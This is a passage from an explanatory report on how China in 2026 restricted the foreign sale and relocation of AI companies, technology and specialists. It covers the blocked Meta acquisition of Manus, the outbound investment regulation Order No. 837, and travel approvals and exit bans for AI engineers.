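|---|---|---|
| Preliminary check | 15 working days | No review needed, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, longer in special circumstances | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

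A review that goes through every stage takes 105 working days, or about five months. Time the parties spend answering requests for more material does not count, and the clock restarts if they revise their plan. They may not go ahead with the investment during the review. The NDRC issued its order four months after Manus announced the sale, so a review that began after the announcement would not have used all 105 days.

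When the office prohibits an investment that has already gone ahead, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and take any other steps needed to restore the situation that existed before the investment. The Measures do not provide for fines, but companies that fail to file when told to, give false information or break the conditions of a clearance get a bad mark in the national credit records, which can lead other agencies to penalise them. The office's decision is final under the Foreign Investment Law, so a company cannot ask for administrative reconsideration or sue.

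Chinese state media say that neither Meta nor Manus filed, but the articles on prohibition deal with investments that the parties have filed. For an unfiled deal, the office must first order the parties to file, and can order disposal if they refuse. The announcement does not make clear whether the companies filed late at the office's request or the office took a shorter route than the text provides.

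The Measures give parties several chances to explain themselves, change the deal or accept conditions, so Chambers infers that the order probably resulted from failed talks. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, told Chinese state television that regulators had investigated and consulted the parties. The March meeting with the founders fits this account. Neither side has described any conditions that might have saved the deal.

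### Jurisdiction over a Singaporean company

The Measures apply to investment within China, but Meta had bought a company registered and headquartered in Singapore. The NDRC has not published a legal theory for applying the Measures to the purchase, and at least three are possible. *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review*, an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, points out that the theory officials settle on will determine how many other relocated start-ups the precedent covers.

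One possible basis for the order is that Meta indirectly acquired businesses that were still in China. Companies in Beijing and Wuhan had belonged to the same group, and Chambers notes that Xiao still held 28% of Beijing Butterfly Effect in early 2025. Because the Measures cover indirect investment, buying a foreign parent could count as buying its Chinese subsidiaries. Many countries make similarly modest claims, but this one would fit Manus poorly. According to Peng and colleagues, the Chinese companies had only non-core business left by the time of the sale, which makes it hard to argue that foreign control of them threatened national security.

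A bolder theory treats the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as a single transaction. Peng and two colleagues, all partners at a Beijing law firm, argue that when a company shifts its core business, technology or team to a foreign affiliate and a foreigner then invests in that affiliate, regulators will consider whether the two steps together lead to an "outflow of key technologies". On this view, Meta bought the assets of a Chinese company by way of Singapore. State media commentaries summarized in Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* made a similar argument. Shen Ziying, one of the three lawyers, was interviewed for the most detailed commentary, so the sources are not independent.

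Trivium China also raises the third possibility, that Manus's technology should never have left China. If the founders exported it without a necessary licence, officials could argue that they never lost authority over it. That argument would require a finding that the technology was restricted, and MOFCOM has not published one.

Chambers favours a version of the single-transaction theory and cites the order's wording as support. It reads the order as prohibiting the acquisition of "the Manus project", and concludes that officials were looking at a continuous technology project rather than shares in one company. The wording is weak evidence for this, because Xinhua's English version uses "project" to describe the acquisition, and Chinese officials commonly use 项目 ("project") for a single investment under review. *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a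 social media account affiliated with state television, omits "project" and paraphrases the decision as "prohibit Meta's acquisition of Manus".

The single-transaction theory is still the most likely of the three, because it matches what state media and the lawyers they consulted have said. However, the remedy does not quite fit the theory, since undoing the whole arrangement would mean bringing the business back to China, and the published order only required the parties to cancel the purchase. The theory also has no obvious limit. Manus was sold within six months of leaving China, but officials have not said whether a company would still count as Chinese after five years abroad, or if only one of its founders had ever worked in Beijing.

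China's claim of jurisdiction would have had little effect if Meta had refused to comply, and Trivium China considered it unclear how the NDRC could enforce an order when neither party was in China. But officials could press Manus's two founders, who were reportedly in China, and its earlier shareholders, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, which depend on the goodwill of Chinese regulators for much of their business. No one has shown that officials threatened any of them, but these ties help explain how an order with no fine attached could undo an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one.

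### Why not export control or antitrust law

Export control looked like the natural basis for acting against the purchase in January, when MOFCOM listed it among the subjects of its inquiry. Officials would have had to identify a particular technology, match it to an entry in the export catalogue and show that it had left China without a licence. Lawyers consulted by Caixin thought the catalogue might restrict Manus's methods for learning users' preferences, or for planning tasks and using other software. Chambers is more doubtful, noting that the catalogue's controls on speech technology and AI interfaces cover only systems designed specifically for Chinese and China's minority languages. Manus was selling mainly to users overseas, so those controls may not have covered its product.

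Even a successful export case might not have achieved what officials wanted, because none of the penalties in the technology trade regulations would have returned Manus to its earlier owners. Trivium China suggested that officials might need to add export charges to the investment order to send a stronger message, since such charges can carry criminal penalties. Officials have not publicly brought any export charges.

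Chinese officials could also block a merger under antitrust law, which they had used for security purposes before. *China's Anti-Monopoly Merger Control and National Security* (Jin and Li, 2023) argues that merger control helped to address national security concerns in its first decade of enforcement. Its examples include Coca-Cola's failed bid for the juice maker Huiyuan. But antitrust reviewers have to find harm to competition in China, and Manus was withdrawing from the Chinese market. One lawyer cited by Caixin thought that Meta could still face a case if the purchase gave it influence over AI services in China, but that would have been difficult to prove. Since 2021, officials have also had less need to present a security objection as a competition problem.

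Yuyuan Tantian gives the official explanation for using a security review: unlike export and data rules, such a review considers the deal as a whole, including the Chinese technology, staff and data behind a foreign company. This explanation is persuasive but incomplete. A security review was also more convenient for officials, who did not have to publish their reasons or defend them in court. They could act without deciding in public whether the agent was a restricted technology, which left the scope of the export catalogue as uncertain as before.

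### What officials feared losing

The order contains no reasons, so the best evidence of what officials regarded as leakage comes from state media and the experts they quoted. Shen named technology, talent and data as the three main risks in such a deal. Dylan Loh, a political scientist in Singapore, similarly said in NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) that Beijing wanted to prevent "talent, tech data and capital leakage". These comments are probably a fair guide to officials' thinking, but they are not official findings. MLex's *China's block of Meta-Manus deal underscores higher bar for cross-border tech deals* (2026) overstates the evidence when it describes the authorities as "explicitly tying" talent to national security, since the NDRC's one-sentence statement did not mention talent.

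The team was probably the most valuable thing that Meta acquired. Xu Shan, of a research academy that works closely with the Chinese industry ministry, objected that the entire core technical team was becoming part of a foreign company. Zhu (2026), a policy researcher at Zhejiang University, defended the order on the state broadcaster's English website and tried to distinguish the team's transfer from ordinary job changes. Zhu wrote that individuals may still move abroad, but that "core teams" in sensitive fields must stay within a regulatory framework. It is unclear how many engineers make a core team, or whether several who resigned separately and joined the same American laboratory would count as one.

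The technology at stake was the agent, not a frontier model. Zhou Mi described Manus as a kind of manager that works out what a user wants, breaks the task into parts and assigns them to different language models. The models belonged to other companies, most of them American. Meta gained the software that the Chinese engineers had built around those models and their experience of making it work. Zhu nevertheless calls AI agents a "core national asset". If officials agree, even a start-up that has not trained its own model can hold technology that the state wants to keep, and a large part of China's AI industry could face this kind of review.

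The case that the purchase leaked data is weaker. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, says in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that Manus reportedly depended on large volumes of user and training data connected to China. Public evidence doesn't establish what those data were, and the Data Security Law's export rules would matter mainly if some of them counted as "important data". The deletions in August covered data from after the purchase, not the earlier data that Zhou describes.

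Ownership appears to have been the deciding factor. By the time Meta bought the company, the engineers and the code had been in Singapore for months, and Benchmark had held a stake for about eight months. Officials had taken no public action against the move or the investment. They intervened when Meta took full control, and Yuyuan Tantian's experts described "actual control" as the red line. Chinese investment firms led the subsequent funding round, and the NDRC has not publicly objected to it, which supports this reading.

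The NDRC did not specify which companies, assets or people the order covered, or how they threatened national security. It gave no public deadline for undoing the deal. It also did not say whether Manus could sell to another foreign buyer, or whether the founders had broken the law when they left China.

### The dispute over the order

Defenders of the order say that China is not trying to stop AI companies from expanding abroad. According to Yuyuan Tantian, Manus was different because its founders first built the product with Chinese resources, then presented the company as Singaporean and sold it to a large foreign company, avoiding Chinese regulation in the process. Zhu argues that security reviews are normal internationally, citing the European Union's investment screening and American limits on investment in Chinese AI. Zhu also contrasts the order with the pressure that the United States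 put on ByteDance to sell TikTok.

The comparison with TikTok is reasonable, though the procedures were less alike. Both governments now look past where a technology company is registered, and Washington barely protested over Manus. Geopolitechs suggests that American officials had their own doubts about the deal. But Congress set out its case against TikTok in a public report, and ByteDance challenged the law up to the Supreme Court. China gave no public reasons for its order, and Meta had no right to appeal.

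Meta has said that it complied with the law but has not published a legal argument. Its most obvious argument would be that a company buying a Singaporean business had no duty to file in Beijing. State media say Meta should have filed because it was taking control of a key Chinese technology. Whether Meta had to file depends on the legal basis for China's jurisdiction, which the NDRC did not state. The Measures allow companies to consult the review office before filing, so Meta and Manus could have asked, although asking might have delayed or ended the sale.

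The main criticism of the policy comes from Trivium China, which argues that founders who cannot tell what counts as a prohibited transfer may become overly cautious, move abroad before they have anything worth reviewing, or avoid starting companies in China at all. The order punished a company for leaving late, so a founder who incorporates in Singapore before hiring anyone and never builds a team in Beijing has little to fear from it. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, sees a similar tension between encouraging companies to expand internationally and keeping strategic talent and technology in China.

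Trivium China argues that if Beijing had let the sale stand, companies more strategically important than Manus, such as DeepSeek, could have followed the same path. Zhou Mi similarly warned on state television that other companies might copy Manus if regulators did nothing. Ren (2026) also supported the decision in *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora’s Box Manus Opened*, but acknowledged that it had shocked venture capital investors. According to the Chambers analysis, the order also protects domestic industry, whose most promising products might otherwise pass to American companies as soon as they succeeded.

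The reply justifies the intervention but not the silence about reasons. A published test could have set out, for example, which technologies need clearance and how long a company remains subject to review after moving. It would have deterred a sale of DeepSeek just as well, and founders of less sensitive companies would have known they were free to go. Officials may have preferred to keep their discretion, since founders could structure their companies to avoid any precise test. The State Council did add to the written rules later in 2026, when it issued regulations on outbound investment.

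## Rules on moving AI companies, money and know-how abroad

The regulations on outbound investment (State Council Order No. 837) are China's most general legal rules on moving a technology company abroad. Premier Li Qiang signed the order on 5 May 2026, eight days after the NDRC announced its decision on Manus, according to Xinhua's *Ministry of Justice, NDRC, and MOFCOM Officials Answer Reporters' Questions* (2026). The government published the order on 1 June, and it took effect on 1 July.

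Officials had begun work on the order before the Manus decision, although its timing makes it look like a reaction to that case. In the same interview, they said the State Council's work plan for 2025 included legislation on outbound investment. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, reports that a State Council meeting approved the order on 17 April, ten days before the Manus decision. The drafters may still have had the case in mind, because MOFCOM had been looking into it since January. None of the order's 34 articles mentions AI.

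Until 2026, the main rules were MOFCOM's 2014 measures and the NDRC's 2017 measures, which required companies to file their overseas investments with the authorities, or to get approval for sensitive ones. The State Council then added a higher-ranking regulation that covers more kinds of investor and adds a security review and fines. The earlier system remains in place, as CMS's *China issues new regulation governing outbound investment activities* (2026) notes.

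### Who counts as an investor

Article 2 defines outbound investment as using assets, equity, financing or guarantees to obtain, directly or indirectly, ownership, control, management rights or similar interests in companies or assets abroad. The NDRC's 2017 measures (企业境外投资管理办法) already covered financing, guarantees and indirect structures, although Reed Smith presents them as additions. The bigger change is that investors now include "resident individuals" in China as well as companies and other organisations.

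This matters to founders, who often own the offshore parts of their companies personally. *《国务院关于对外投资的规定》重点条款的深度解读* (Lan, Wang and Xie, 2026), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains that neither ministry's rules covered individuals who invested abroad directly. The NDRC did apply its rules by analogy to individuals who invested through overseas companies they controlled. A founder setting up an offshore parent would normally register with the foreign exchange authorities under Circular 37, a 2014 notice that lets residents raise money through an offshore company and invest it back in China.

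The State Council may have included individuals mainly because households hold more wealth abroad. *China's New Landscape for Individual Outbound Investment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026), also from Han Kun, links the change to years of growth in the foreign assets of Chinese individuals and families.

Article 33 left the detailed rules for individuals to the NDRC and MOFCOM. Caixin's *China's Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026) reports that the NDRC consulted on a draft in August. The NDRC published its new measures (对外投资管理办法) on 22 October, and they replaced the 2017 measures on 1 December. An NDRC official told Xinhua in October that the new measures also apply to individuals. The State Council's order does not define "resident", so it is unclear whether a founder who has already settled in Singapore counts as an investor under it.

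### Technology, data and staff

Article 13 deals most directly with leakage. When investing abroad, investors may not export or use prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission. The same goes for controlled goods, services and related data. Investors also may not get around the controls by having people carry technology abroad, whether by sending technical staff, organising people to work in another country, giving guidance across the border or arranging training.

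Lan and colleagues stress that Article 13 creates no new licence. Whether a company may send an engineer to Singapore still depends on whether the engineer would transfer something on a control list. The 2001 technology trade regulations already treated transfers of know-how and technical services as exports. But officials applied them mainly to contracts, and a company that helps its own affiliate informally may never sign one. The State Council named the informal methods, which made it harder to argue that they are not exports.

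Article 4 of MOFCOM's 2014 measures on overseas investment (境外投资管理办法) barred investments that exported prohibited technology, and Article 7 required approval, instead of a simple filing, for those that exported restricted technology. Reed Smith therefore goes too far in saying that earlier investment rules had no connection to export controls.

AI companies may struggle to tell what counts as a transfer. In another Han Kun commentary, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) advise them to check whether overseas teams can access model parameters or development systems in China. An engineer in Singapore who logs in to a server in Beijing could receive restricted technology without anyone carrying it abroad. Xie, Huang and colleagues also ask whether running a model on foreign servers amounts to sending data abroad or exporting a technical service.

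Article 22 also requires companies and individuals in China to follow the rules on state secrets, data and technology exports before they provide evidence to a foreign court in a dispute over an outbound investment. If an American court asked for the source code of a Chinese company's AI model in such a case, the company might first need permission from the Chinese authorities.

### The outbound security review

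Article 15 authorizes the NDRC and MOFCOM, with other agencies, to review outbound investments that "affect or may affect national security". They can also review any transfer or disposal of the related assets and rights.

The power over disposals could matter most to AI companies. In the Manus case, officials had to apply rules on investment within China to the sale of a company registered in Singapore. According to Lan and colleagues, the new review applies to Chinese investors wherever their assets are. Officials could now review the sale of a Singaporean company by a founder living in China, even if the company had no business left in China. The review applies whether or not the original investment needed approval, and it can cover holdings that predate the order.

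Xie and colleagues compare the review to the American outbound investment rules that made Benchmark's stake in Manus a legal risk. Those rules are sometimes called "reverse CFIUS" after the US committee that screens foreign investment. The Chinese review is broader because it has no list of sectors or countries and covers sales as well as purchases.

The order sets no deadlines or filing thresholds for the review. In June, Lan and colleagues pointed out that companies had no formal way to seek clearance for a transaction outside the approval and filing system. They suggested that companies approach officials informally and keep a record of the risk assessment. The NDRC official who explained the new measures in October discussed approvals, filings and reports, but not how the security review would work.

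### Penalties

Article 27 sets fines for investors as a share of the amount invested. An investor who fails to get a required approval or make a required filing must correct the breach, give up any illegal gains and pay a fine of 0.1% to 0.5%. If the investor refuses to correct the breach, the authorities can stop the investment, order the sale of the shares or assets, and fine the investor 0.5% to 1%. The higher rate also applies to anyone who makes a prohibited investment and ignores an order to withdraw. The managers responsible can be fined 20,000 to 50,000 yuan, or up to 100,000 yuan for a prohibited investment.

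Some English accounts give percentages ten times too high, apparently from a misreading of the per-mille sign in the Chinese text as a percent sign. Examples are the commentary by Xie and colleagues and *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), from the newsletter Tracking People's Daily.

These fines are small for an AI company, since the fine on a $2 million investment could not exceed $20,000. More seriously, the authorities can force the sale of the overseas company and ban an investor from outbound investment for one to three years. Article 28 provides similar powers against people who obstruct a security review or disobey its result, along with a fine of unspecified size.

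According to Lan and colleagues, the ministries' older rules relied on warnings, orders to correct violations and the cancellation of approvals. The main deterrent was that a company without the right papers could not send money abroad. That would have done little to deter a start-up that needed to move code and people more than money.

The order sets no specific fine for breaches of Article 13. Lan and colleagues think the article gives officials an independent basis for punishment, but Article 30 leaves breaches of other laws to the authorities that enforce them. An investor who exported restricted technology without permission would therefore probably face a greater risk under the technology trade regulations, which allow fines of up to five times the gains.

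### A move from Beijing to Singapore

Suppose a founder living in Beijing owns a company that has built an AI agent. She sets up a Singaporean company, which buys the Beijing company and becomes its parent. The Beijing company licenses its code to the parent, and ten of its engineers move to Singapore. A year later, she sells the parent to an American company while still living in Beijing.

| Act | Rule it triggers | Position before July 2026 |
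|---|---|---|
| The founder sets up the Singaporean company | Articles 2 and 12: she is an investor and must complete any approval, filing or currency registration that applies | Usually only registration under Circular 37 |
| The Singaporean company buys the Beijing company | Rules on foreign investment in China, possibly including security review | The same |
| The Beijing company licenses the code | Technology trade regulations: a licence if the technology is restricted; Article 13 also binds the founder | The licence requirement already applied |
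| Ten engineers move | Article 13, if the move transfers prohibited or restricted technology | Technical services already counted as exports, but officials looked mainly at contracts |
| User or training data go to Singapore | Data Security Law; Article 13 for data related to controlled technology | The Data Security Law already applied |
| The founder sells the parent | Article 15: possible outbound security review | No separate outbound review |

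If the code contains restricted technology, the Beijing company needs permission before it can negotiate the licence, even though the founder controls both sides. Moving the engineers without permission could also breach Article 13, because they would take the same know-how with them. If the code is unrestricted, the company only has to register the contract, and Article 13 does not prevent the engineers from leaving.

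Who arranges the move also matters. A founder who offers ten engineers jobs in Singapore and handles their relocation is organising people to work abroad, as Article 13 describes. An engineer who resigns and finds a job there independently probably falls outside the article, because it binds investors.

The founder could instead have the Beijing company set up a Singaporean subsidiary, a type of corporate investment the ministries have long regulated. Under the new NDRC measures, the company would file with the provincial authorities if the project were non-sensitive and worth less than $300 million, according to the thresholds in Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026). MOFCOM's older rules would still require approval if the investment involved exporting restricted technology.

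Companies would still have to report to the government after moving abroad. The NDRC measures introduce an annual report and expand the duty to report "major adverse situations" abroad. According to China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026), these include foreign demands to hand over technology or dispose of a stake. That description fits the pressure on ByteDance over TikTok, although the NDRC did not name the app. Reporting such a demand would give officials a chance to intervene before a company agreed to a forced sale.

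The new measures also affect the advisers who design these structures. Articles 48 and 67 set duties and liability for professional service firms, according to lawyers quoted in 杭州网's *护航对外投资高质量发展，新办法12月1日起施行* (2026), a reprint from the People's Daily. A law firm that helped a client hide a relocation could now be held liable.

### Supply chains, American capital and companies that have already left

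In April 2026 the State Council issued separate provisions on industrial and supply chain security. Like Order No. 837, they are published law, but they bear on AI less directly because they concern the security of whole industries. They are relevant to the sale of AI companies because whoever buys a supplier can decide whom it supplies. If Chinese manufacturers came to depend on one AI company's software, selling that company to a foreign buyer could threaten a supply chain even if no secret left the country.

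The evidence that China controls American investment in its AI companies is weaker. Press reports based on anonymous sources say that AI developers such as Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, must obtain approval before taking US money. If the reports are accurate, the practice goes beyond the published rules on foreign investment. An American fund buying 5% of a developer would not normally gain control, so those rules would not require it to file. Order No. 837 does not cover such a purchase either, because it regulates investment leaving China.

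Officials might see foreign capital as a leakage risk because investors may receive technical information, a board seat and influence over where the company is based. Manus decided to leave China about two months after Benchmark invested, though partly for other reasons. An approval requirement would let officials intervene at the funding stage, before a company had any reason to leave.

Reports that officials are investigating other start-ups that moved abroad also rest on anonymous sources. These reports are weaker evidence of policy than the Manus order, since an investigation can end without a finding. For companies that left before July 2026, Order No. 837 mainly affects what they do next. Lan and colleagues say that founders with existing offshore structures have had to comply with Article 13 since the order took effect, and that officials can review a later sale under Article 15.

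### The case for the rules and the case against

Officials argue that the order makes overseas expansion more orderly. In the June interview, they said that rules scattered across ministries no longer suited a period of rising geopolitical risk. They had consulted more than 100 central and local bodies in three rounds. Article 5 confirms that investors make their own decisions and bear their own risks, and other articles provide for legal, financial and consular help. The order also allows China to retaliate against foreign discrimination, including by restricting technology exports. The officials called this power "protective" and "defensive".

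Global Times, a state newspaper, rejects the charge that China is building an "economic fortress" to lock in capital and technology. It quotes the economist Tian Yun as saying that the authorities are encouraging companies to invest abroad, and it notes that annual outbound investment grew from $158.3 billion in 2017 to $213.6 billion in 2025. These figures end before the new rules began, so they show only that companies could expand abroad under the old ones.

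Critics reply that the rules could restrict ordinary businesses. Tracking People's Daily argues that officials could use Article 13 to stop a Western technology company that depends on Chinese suppliers or skilled staff from moving its investment out of China. Conventus Law (2026) calls the order China's clearest legal basis yet for reviewing, limiting and unwinding overseas deals that involve national security or technology.

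The objection is weaker against Article 13 than against Article 15. Article 13 restricts only technology already under export control, so a company with an ordinary product can still send staff abroad and train foreign colleagues. The security review in Article 15 is not limited to controlled technology. Lawyers can check a product against the export catalogue, even if some entries are vague, but they cannot tell a founder whether officials will later decide that a sale "may affect national security". A clearance procedure with deadlines, like the one for foreign investment in China, would remove much of this uncertainty.

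## Travel approval and exit bans for AI specialists

Order No. 837 binds investors, so it does little to stop an AI engineer from resigning and taking a job abroad. Chinese authorities can control such departures through prior travel approval and the exit bans that Order No. 841 has allowed since September 2026. No published rule requires the staff of private AI companies to seek travel approval, and almost everything known about the practice comes from anonymous sources.

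Prior travel approval and exit bans affect engineers differently, though press accounts often treat them as one measure. Prior approval applies to people who have broken no rule, and an employer or agency can run it without involving the border police. Border officers enforce exit bans, which require a breach when imposed under the technology clause of Order No. 841.

### Controls on travel before 2026

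Chinese authorities restricted the travel of valuable specialists long before AI became a priority. For years they have limited trips abroad by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, according to a Bloomberg report of 26 May 2026, republished in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). State-owned enterprises also keep the passports of senior executives and Communist Party officials, so they must ask before leaving the country. In some cases these older controls also applied to relatives, according to Wu (吳, 2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, an article for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

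People who take these posts can expect limits on their travel, but a programmer who joins a private start-up has normally not agreed to such limits.

Travel controls on private-sector AI engineers seem to have begun with a duty to report. Bloomberg's sources said that some engineers had for some time been required to tell the authorities about their travel plans, but did not necessarily need approval. In early 2025, after DeepSeek's reasoning model drew worldwide attention, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not banned them from going. The Journal's sources described a fear of leakage, that travellers might reveal how far Chinese AI had advanced, and a separate fear that the United States might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip.

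In March 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of some DeepSeek research staff. China's Passport Law forbids anyone to withhold a passport illegally, but an employee who has handed one over at an employer's request may not be in a strong position to complain. Whatever the legal status of the request, employees without their passports need the company's permission in practice to travel abroad.

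### Approval at Alibaba, DeepSeek and other companies

The May 2026 report described a firmer requirement. Government agencies had begun telling people in advanced AI work, including start-up founders, researchers and executives, that they needed approval from "relevant authorities" before travelling abroad. The report named DeepSeek and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company that develops the Qwen models, as employers of those affected.

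Officials reportedly choose people individually, based more on how important they judge each person to be to the country than on seniority or employer. A junior researcher who designed a valuable training method could therefore need approval while a vice-president in charge of marketing did not. This approach fits the concern with tacit knowledge better than a rule based on job titles would, but it is hard to predict because nobody outside the government knows how officials measure importance. Bloomberg could not establish how many people were on the list or which roles officials might add.

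The report did not identify the agencies that decide on travel requests. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, and it may not be the agency that runs the system. Different agencies may handle different companies, or a local office may pass on decisions made in Beijing. The reports also leave out how long approval takes, whether officials give reasons for a refusal, and whether they judge a trip by its destination or by its purpose.

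Accounts conflict on whether private companies hold researchers' passports. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says Bloomberg reported that researchers at several private companies must surrender their passports to their employers. The version of the Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint mentions held passports only at state-owned enterprises. The Information's account of DeepSeek makes the practice plausible at other AI companies, but there is little evidence that it has spread.

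A smaller disagreement concerns when the controls at DeepSeek began. The Next Web dates them to 2026, a year later than The Information's report. Both could be right if High-Flyer first collected passports in 2025 and government agencies began requiring approval in 2026. A later Bloomberg report supports this sequence by dating the restrictions on private AI specialists to the beginning of 2026.

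An engineer who travelled without the required approval would not necessarily be stopped at the border. In a commentary on Order No. 841, Song and Guan (2026), of the law firm Han Kun, distinguish an organisation's internal approval procedures from a formal exit restriction. They discuss public officials, whose failure to get permission is generally an internal matter. Border officers can stop a traveller on this basis only if a competent authority has imposed a restriction and notified the immigration administration. The same reasoning ought to apply to a private company's staff. Most engineers would probably still ask for permission, because if they left without it they could lose their job and their employer could lose the goodwill of officials.

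### Spouses and children

On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies now also need permission to go abroad, even for a short trip (summarized in detail by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, 2026). Officials consider these executives' work critical to national security. Two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists to get approval for their relatives' travel, and officials were expected to extend the requirement to more people over time.

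Wu points out that the rule requires specialists to ask for permission to travel but does not prohibit travel. It is unclear whether every specialist who needs approval must also seek it for their family. The wording of the summaries suggests that only some must, since Bloomberg described the specialists as including start-up founders and company heads but mentioned families only in connection with "certain" executives.

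According to Wu, officials want to prevent technology from leaking through key staff and their close relatives. This reason alone is a weak explanation for restricting relatives, because most spouses and children know nothing about training a model. Restricting them makes more sense as a way to get the specialist to return. An executive on a business trip may be less likely to take a job in California if the rest of the family is in Hangzhou. Wu reports similar speculation that the stated reason is personal safety but the real purpose is to prevent whole families from leaving together. Officials have not published either explanation.

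All the 2026 evidence for prior approval comes from Bloomberg. Reuters relayed Bloomberg's May report in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify it. Wu, InternetUA and Jeong's article for a South Korean news site, *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), all rely on Bloomberg for the September report, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. No government agency has published the list or the criteria, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to questions in May.

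Even so, the practice probably exists. Bloomberg spoke to several people on two occasions, and other news organisations with their own sources had described milder versions in 2025. The number of people affected is much less certain, because the reports are compatible with a list of a few dozen or several thousand.

### What Order No. 841 added

Order No. 841, by contrast, is a published regulation. Premier Li Qiang signed it, and the government released the text on 31 July 2026. Most of its 19 articles cover matters unrelated to technology, such as warnings about dangerous destinations, false visa applications and the agencies that arrange travel documents. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), an English notice on the government's website, does not mention technology and says only that the regulation "refines restrictive measures".

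The officials responsible were more direct in a Chinese-language interview with Xinhua. Representatives of the justice ministry, the public security ministry and the immigration administration listed several problems that the rules on Chinese travellers were meant to address. Besides gambling and telecoms fraud, they mentioned people who had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. The officials gave no examples or numbers.

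Article 4 sets out three grounds on which the authorities can forbid a Chinese citizen to leave. The table follows the official Chinese text.

| Ground | Who decides | When the ban starts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud, or for illegal exit or entry | Immigration authorities | When the penalty ends | Six months to three years |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after embassies or other bodies have verified the facts | On return to China | Six months to three years |
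| Breach of export control, technology trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another relevant State Council department | Not specified | Not specified |

The technology ground for an exit ban is the only one without a fixed term. Song and Guan point this out, as does Ning Zhou (2026) in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper. The order does not require officials to review a ban after a certain time or to lift it when the risk has passed. An open term could have a practical reason, since some technical knowledge goes out of date within months and some stays valuable for many years, but a rule could allow for that by requiring a fresh decision every six months. Under the order as written, someone who committed a minor breach could in principle wait longer to leave the country than someone who had served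 a detention for document fraud.

Immigration authorities can use the document-fraud ground only after someone has received a penalty. The order does not require a fine, a criminal charge or a court judgment before a ban for a technology breach, so MOFCOM could apparently decide for itself that an engineer had broken the rules and impose the ban at the same time.

Some English and Chinese summaries make the ground for exit bans sound even broader. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export control information, reads the order as allowing bans on people who may threaten national security even if they have not broken specific rules, such as those on exports. The Chinese sentence, however, lets the authorities forbid exit when a citizen "violates" the rules and the violation "may endanger" industrial or technological security. There is no "or" between the two conditions. Sinocism's *Regulation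 of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) also translates the sentence as describing a breach committed "in ways that may endanger" that security. The officials who explained the order to Xinhua likewise stated the two conditions as one, without the comma that separates them in the text.

Article 3 also lets border officers refuse exit to a traveller who makes a false statement. Travellers must have true and lawful reasons for their applications, and officers can ask for documents and electronic data to check those reasons. Officers might therefore refuse exit to an engineer who claimed to be going on holiday but was travelling to a job interview, even if the engineer had not exported anything.

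### Reasons, notice and appeal

Under Article 6, the authority that imposes an exit ban must give the person a written statement of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. It must also notify the immigration administration, whose officers enforce the ban. Officials presented the written statement as a protection for travellers, and if the authorities provide it, a banned engineer will at least know what they are alleged to have done.

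However, the authorities need not inform the person if doing so might affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. Chinese doctrine counts technological security as part of national security, so officials could invoke this exception to keep the reasons secret in many technology cases. The exception matters much less in the document-fraud cases, which usually concern a penalty the person already knows about.

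Someone who receives no letter may first learn of the ban at passport control. Officers there can tell the traveller only what the deciding authority's notice allows. Song and Guan say the written notice comes before the restriction takes effect, but Article 6 does not require this order.

A person who knows about the ban can contest it, a right Meta did not have in the Manus case. Under China's general law on administrative review, a challenge to a ministry's decision goes first to the same ministry. After that, the person can sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling. An engineer would still struggle to win in court, because the court would have to overrule a ministry's judgment about whether a piece of technical knowledge "may" endanger an industry.

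People who need prior approval have even less recourse. If an employer passes on an unwritten refusal from an unnamed agency, there may be no formal decision to appeal.

### An engineer who joins a foreign competitor

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI laboratory knows how her company trains its models and accepts a job with a foreign rival. Neither her occupation nor the job offer breaches any export rule. To ban her from leaving China on the technology ground, MOFCOM would have to identify a rule she had broken.

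The technology trade regulations are the most obvious rules that might cover an engineer who leaves for a job abroad. Article 2 lists the transfer of technical secrets as one form of technology export and ends with a reference to other forms. But the transfer must take place through trade, investment or cooperation, and an employment contract does not fit easily into any of these. The regulations would apply much more clearly if the engineer sold her new employer a confidential training recipe, or advised its staff from Beijing before she left.

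If the engineer is accused of exporting technology without a licence, the technology must also be on a control list. The ministries proposed many additions to the export catalogue in October 2026, but the version in force when she accepts the job may not cover methods for training large language models. The ministries also introduced a temporary duty to register exports of the proposed technologies. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026) applies that duty to three situations: a transfer of ownership, a licence for use abroad, and a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control. MOFCOM can add others by notice. A change of employer is not among the three, so the engineer would not break the registration rule just by resigning and moving.

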